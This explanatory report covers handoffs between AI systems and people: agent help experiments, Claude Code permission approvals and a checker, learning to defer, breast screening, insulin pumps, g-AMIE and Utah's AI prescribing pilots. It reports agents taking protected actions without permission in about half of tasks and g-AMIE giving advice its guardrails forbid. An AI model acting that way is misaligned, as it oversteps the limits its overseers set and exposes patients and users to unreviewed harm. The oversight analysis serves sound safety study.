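Volunteering information led to success on 27 tasks that the partnership had failed, but to failure on 13 that it had solved. In those 13, the input came too early or distracted the agent. In research, there were eight gains and seven losses.

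Wu and colleagues then allowed only one form of participation at a time. For three of the problems in the table, the figures are the share of tasks solved out of those the agent had failed alone. For protected actions, they are the share of tasks in which the agent did nothing without permission.

| Problem | Answering questions | Giving feedback | Authorising actions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
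| Missing information | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Work that needs repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| A goal that changes midway | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| Protected actions | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

The clearest result is that agents took protected actions without permission in about half of the tasks even when their questions were answered, and that a separate authorisation step prevented this. The other differences are less certain. Only 18 tasks involved a changing goal, so the lead of 44% over 33% comes from one or two tasks.

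All five models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may need help less often or use it better. GPT-4.1 also simulated the human and judged the results. Changing the simulated person's personality moved the success rate in bargaining tasks by 63 points, and real people would vary more and get tired of being asked for help.

### Approving out of habit

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of the tool's requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of its plans. Most of the single actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

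An experiment gives better evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Willison (2026), in a blog post about the results, agrees that constant requests for confirmation don't make people act safely, but points out that the checker would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

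In August, Anthropic made an automated checker the default for new sessions on several plans, so users now have far fewer permission requests to review. Many people had already stopped reviewing them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests.

With fewer requests, people can give each one more attention, but they may also know less about what the agent has been doing. When the checker has blocked three actions in a row, the user takes over a task that is already going badly, perhaps after not watching it for an hour. Bainbridge described the same situation in control rooms. Zhu and Cai warn that a takeover button does not prove that the person beside it has effective control.

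## Clinical decisions passed between AI and clinicians

A program that examines photographs of moles faces the same choice as the shop's agent with two open orders. It can settle a case itself or pass it to a person. But a mistake can now cost a life, and the doctor who receives the case may also be wrong, so a sensible rule compares the two:

refer if machine's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of delay.

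To find an expected loss, multiply the chance of each possible mistake by the harm it would do, then add up the results.

### One mole, worked through

Suppose, using invented figures, that missing a melanoma counts as a loss of 100, a needless biopsy as a loss of 5, and waiting for a dermatologist's appointment as a loss of 1. The dermatologist recognises 90% of melanomas and clears 80% of harmless moles. The program can dismiss the mole or book a biopsy directly, and it picks whichever has the lower expected loss.

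If the program estimates a 12% chance of melanoma, the expected loss is 0.12 × 100 = 12 for dismissing the mole and 0.88 × 5 = 4.4 for a biopsy. Referring the patient to the dermatologist has an expected loss of 0.12 × 0.10 × 100 = 1.2 from missed melanomas and 0.88 × 0.20 × 5 = 0.88 from needless biopsies, and the delay adds 1. The total is 3.08, the lowest of the three, so the program should refer the patient.

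| Chance of melanoma | Program's better option | Program's loss | Dermatologist's loss plus delay | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Dismiss | 1.0 | 2.1 | Program |
| 12% | Biopsy | 4.4 | 3.1 | Dermatologist |
| 60% | Biopsy | 2.0 | 7.4 | Program |

At 60%, a second opinion does more harm than good, because the dermatologist would miss one melanoma in ten. This assumes that the dermatologist doesn't know the program's estimate. One who did would probably order the biopsy too, so whether the program should refer the case depends partly on what it tells the dermatologist.

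### Learning when to defer

In practice nobody hands the program a table of the doctor's error rates. It has to learn them from past cases.

In *rejection learning*, an older method, the program decides whenever its confidence is above a fixed threshold and otherwise passes the case to a doctor, without considering how well the doctor is likely to do. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, in which the program also considers this. In the paper's example, a program is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass all of these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide despite its low confidence. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should also defer less often for that group.

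Madras and colleagues also prove that the two methods coincide when the doctor's expected loss is the same for every case. Learning to defer therefore has an advantage only when the doctor does better on some cases than on others.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is for the program to defer if the doctor is at least as likely to be right as the program's best guess. They also allow for a penalty for asking the doctor. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes this penalty too, as a fixed amount added to the expert's errors. Suppose the program is 85% likely to be right and the doctor 90%. If the penalty for asking is equivalent to eight percentage points of accuracy, the program should decide.

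A developer can apply the rule by training the program on all patients and then comparing estimates of how often it and the doctor are right, but Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the program is too simple to do well on everyone. For example, 700 patients might be of a kind that the doctor always diagnoses correctly and 300 of a kind that the doctor finds hard. A program trained on all 1,000 might get 80% of the hard cases right and make 60 mistakes. If it learned during training to leave the 700 to the doctor, it could specialise in the hard cases, get 95% of them right and make 15 mistakes.

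Neither paper tested its method on doctors at work. Madras and colleagues simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, and Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiment used synthetic experts.

### Tired, busy or uninformed

A program trained on a dermatologist's past decisions models how that dermatologist performed under past conditions. If those conditions change, the rule can give the wrong answer even though the program hasn't changed. The next table varies the dermatologist's state for the mole with a 12% chance of melanoma, where the program's own loss is 4.4.

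| Dermatologist | Loss from mistakes | Cost of delay | Total | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, informed and available | 2.1 | 1 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Tired, recognises only 70% of melanomas | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 | No |
| Sees only the photograph, recognises 80% and clears 70% of harmless moles | 3.7 | 1 | 4.7 | No |
| Has a long waiting list | 2.1 | 3 | 5.1 | No |

A program that assumed the first row applied would refer the patient in all four situations. In the last three, it would do better to book the biopsy itself.

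Referrals can also make further referrals a bad idea. If the program sends more patients to the clinic, the waiting list grows and the dermatologist has less time for each patient, so both terms on the right of the rule increase. The same thing happens in the remote operators' queue, only faster. A hospital could update the cost of delay every day from the actual waiting list, which is easy to measure. The dermatologist's fatigue is harder to measure, and a program that had to judge it would have the same problems as a car's driver monitor.

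Researchers have begun to relax the assumption of one unchanging expert. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers sending the expert advice along with the case. Such advice could help with the third row, where the dermatologist makes mistakes because information is missing.

### CoDoC and breast screening

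The best-known medical application is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. It works with an existing imaging model that scores each scan for how likely disease is. CoDoC compares past scores with what clinicians decided and whether disease was actually present, then learns for which scores the model was more reliable and for which the clinicians were. It doesn't need the scans themselves, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product without access to that product's internal workings.

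The researchers tested CoDoC on breast cancer and tuberculosis screening records. In the UK's breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. Compared with this process, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

These results come from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical. The test replayed decisions that readers had made while reading every scan. If CoDoC had been filtering their work, they would have seen a different mix of scans. For example, if 8 in 1,000 women have cancer and the system refers a third of the women, including 7 of the 8, the share with cancer among the scans that readers see rises from 0.8% to 2.1%. Old records can't show how this would affect readers, who might become more alert or quicker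 to suspect cancer in healthy women because cancers turn up more often, or might trust the system's selection too much.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested a more cautious design. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening in which an AI score decided how many radiologists would read the mammogram. Most low-scoring mammograms got one reader and high-scoring ones got two. Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and took 44% fewer readings. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial supports using AI to allocate doctors' attention and provides much less evidence for letting it clear patients alone.

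### Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

With automated insulin delivery, control passes within minutes, often while the patient is asleep, whereas screening leaves days for a second opinion. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the background flow of insulin from a pump. The patient still has to enter meals into the pump.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016 as the first pump of this kind, left automatic mode in stages:

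1. The program could no longer trust its data or its own dosing. It might have lost the sensor's signal, suspected the readings, or delivered the most or least insulin it was allowed for several hours.
2. The pump alerted the patient and asked for whatever was missing, such as a blood test from a finger. In the meantime it delivered insulin at a fixed rate, which it calculated from recent doses and kept low enough to limit the risk of low blood sugar.
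3. If the patient solved the problem, automatic dosing resumed. If 90 minutes passed without a solution, the pump switched to manual mode. It told the patient that automatic mode had ended and continued at a rate programmed beforehand.

Some problems, such as glucose that stayed very high, ended automatic mode without the intermediate stage.

Insulin keeps flowing even if the patient doesn't respond, so a sleeping patient doesn't cause a gap in control of the background dose. The patient and clinician have agreed on the manual rate in advance, so nobody has to negotiate it during the night.

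An example with invented figures shows why the pump switches to a fixed rate instead of keeping its last one. Suppose a patient normally needs 1 unit of insulin an hour. Glucose has risen to 220 mg/dL, and the pump is delivering 3 units an hour to lower it when the sensor fails. If each extra unit eventually lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, another 90 minutes at that rate would deliver 3 extra units and bring glucose down to 70, where low blood sugar begins. It could fall well below that if the patient had just been for a run. At the normal rate, glucose would stay around 220 for those 90 minutes, which is undesirable but rarely dangerous. A bumpless transfer would be wrong here because the last rate made sense only while the sensor worked.

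When the pump falls back to manual mode, nothing corrects a high reading unless the patient does. A patient who silenced the alarm without reading it may believe that the pump is still correcting high readings, a form of mode confusion that also worries carmakers.

Frequent exits on this early model became a common reason for people, especially teenagers, to give up on automatic mode. Later pumps need fewer finger tests and leave automatic mode less often. A single unnecessary exit is safe, but it disrupts sleep and frustrates the patient, and a patient who switches the automation off for good loses its protection every night.

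### Consultations that a physician reviews later

An AI system can also interview a patient and leave the decision to a physician who reads the record hours later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested this with g-AMIE, a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE with guardrails that forbid it from giving individual medical advice. The system takes the patient's history by text, then writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician checks and edits these and is accountable for the result.

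The researchers used 60 simulated cases to compare g-AMIE with primary care physicians and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions. Another physician later reviewed the work. Raters judged g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans more accurate and appropriate, and preferred its notes and messages after review.

g-AMIE gave no individual advice in 90.0% of its cases, about the same rate as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and a higher rate than the physicians. In the remaining cases it did give advice, in effect acting before anyone had taken responsibility, although raters usually found only one piece of advice per case. A later review can correct such advice only if the patient hasn't already followed it.

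Missing questions are harder to catch. On eliciting "red flag" symptoms, which point to something dangerous, g-AMIE scored 64.2%, against 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups. Suppose a patient with back pain has also lost feeling in the groin, a sign of pressure on the nerves that needs treatment within hours. If the interviewer never asks about this, the note will contain nothing alarming, and the reviewer may approve a sensible plan for an ordinary bad back. The reviewer's approval confirms that the plan fits the note, but it can't confirm that the note describes the patient accurately. A list of the questions asked and the standard ones not asked would at least make the omission visible.

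The comparison is probably biased in the AI's favor, because clinicians don't normally take a history without giving any advice, and the human groups had to do so by text with simulated patients. The result shows that a physician can supervise such consultations afterwards, but it provides little evidence about how AI compares with a doctor working normally.

Delayed review also needs a rule for what to do when the reviewing physician doesn't answer. Under the guardrails, nothing happens until a physician answers, which is a safe default for a patient with a mild rash. But waiting is dangerous for the patient with nerve symptoms, so the system should send urgent cases to emergency care without waiting for review.

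### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, AI systems have started making prescribing decisions for real patients. The state can temporarily waive some of its rules so that companies can test AI, and it has done so for two pilots in which physician review loosens in stages.

Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In each group of medicines, physicians review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after it has gone. The system then works alone apart from random checks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the system must escalate any case that is complex, falls outside its guidelines or involves conflicting information, and patients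 and pharmacists can always ask for a physician.

Nolla Health's system, whose one-year pilot ends on 5 October 2027, goes further and issues first prescriptions, though only for acne treatments applied to the skin. Bruce reported the approval for Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from approved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

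In the first stage, the AI proposes and the physician decides whether to commit. From the second stage on, the AI commits without waiting for the physician, who can only correct mistakes afterward. Daily review limits how long a mistake lasts, but with weekly sampling, most mistakes will go unreviewed. If a physician checks one prescription in ten, a bad one has a 90% chance of going unchecked.

The stages are also too small to rule out uncommon harm, even if physicians find no harmful errors. The table gives the harmful-error rate at which physicians would still find none in a stage about one time in twenty.

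| Stage | Cases reviewed | Harmful error rate that could go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, review before issue | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, daily review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, review before issue, per group of medicines | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, review afterwards, per group of medicines | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The 0.6% figure may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but it is less acceptable for Doctronic's list, which includes drugs for heart failure and diabetes.

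The early results from Doctronic are hard to interpret. Its own physicians supplied the data for the first five months, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that robust evidence of benefits didn't yet exist.

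Nonalgorithmic reports later figures from an investigation by journalists in Utah. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. The rest could include cases that went to a physician, medicines that weren't eligible and people who gave up, which are very different outcomes for a patient. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, two physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up more than 2% of that group.

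The company reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% for the first loosening of review and above 99% for the next, so 97% would fall short if the company and the office count agreement the same way. An agreement rate can also hide dangerous errors, because a system that agreed with physicians on every easy request and missed every dangerous one could still pass 98%.

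In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state declined because a physician was still reviewing every refill. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, takes a milder view and counts the staged review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards.

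The most serious objection is that the system may lack the data it needs to escalate the right cases. Some medicines on the list require regular blood tests, but Jaiswal and colleagues, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. A patient whose kidneys have started to fail may feel well and answer every question honestly. Without that data, the system would find no conflict or complexity and would renew the drug. The same problem arises when a car fails to detect a pedestrian and so never alerts its driver to take over.

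Responsibility is also harder to trace than in an ordinary renewal, which one named physician signs. Jaiswal and colleagues list the developer, the physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Each of the five could blame another if a renewal goes wrong. The company carries malpractice insurance and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but the terms of service cap damages and deny that a physician–patient relationship exists.

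### I-PASS, the handoff between shifts

Hospitals have much more evidence about handoffs between people. When doctors change shifts, the arriving doctor may not know the patients, and the I-PASS program sets out what the handoff should cover. MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* lists its five parts as illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. For the synthesis, the arriving doctor restates the main points and the departing doctor corrects any mistakes. This resembles the pilots' spoken exchange, except that the arriving doctor has to restate the information as well as accept the handoff.

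*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the main test of I-PASS. Between 2011 and 2013, Amy Starmer of Boston Children's Hospital and colleagues introduced I-PASS to trainee doctors in nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada, along with communication training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the trainees using it. They counted medical errors before and after the change, across 10,740 admissions.

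| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, calls I-PASS the gold standard for clinical handoffs. The Hospitalist (2015) cautions that a before-and-after study can't prove that the programme caused the improvement, since something else might have changed at the same time. The last row of the table makes another cause somewhat less likely. If the hospitals had been treating healthier children in the second period, unpreventable harm should have fallen too, but it barely changed. However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and because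 the hospitals introduced all parts of the programme together, nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the read-back.

An AI system could use the same format. Suppose one that handles refills passes a request for levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, to a physician.

| Part | What the physician gets or gives |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, but with a new symptom |
| Patient summary | Aged 58, on the same dose for six years, reports a racing heart since last month |
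| Action list | Decide whether to renew for 90 days |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | The system can see no thyroid test. The patient has 12 tablets left, one a day |
| Synthesis by receiver | The physician replies: "30 days only, and a thyroid test this week, because the dose may be too high" |

The reply is better evidence than a click on "approve" that the physician read the note carefully. A physician who had skimmed it would probably have left out the test, and the software could then have asked about it before releasing the prescription. The system keeps the case until a reply arrives, and the tablet count shows how long it can safely wait.

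Much of what made I-PASS work may not carry over to a machine. The departing doctor in the study had usually seen the patient, could answer questions that the note didn't cover and could hear doubt in a colleague's voice. Software can compare the words of a reply with the record, but a correct restatement doesn't prove understanding. A physician on the fiftieth refill of the day may repeat the key phrase out of habit, much as Claude Code's testers approved dangerous commands. The software's account is also limited to the data it received, so read-back can catch what the receiver misheard but can't reveal a blood test that neither side knows exists.

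Time also limits its use. At two and a half minutes each, 100 referrals would take a physician more than four hours. A refill service could hardly spend that long on every request, but it could ask for a restatement only when the note contains an open question or a drug that does serious harm at the wrong dose.
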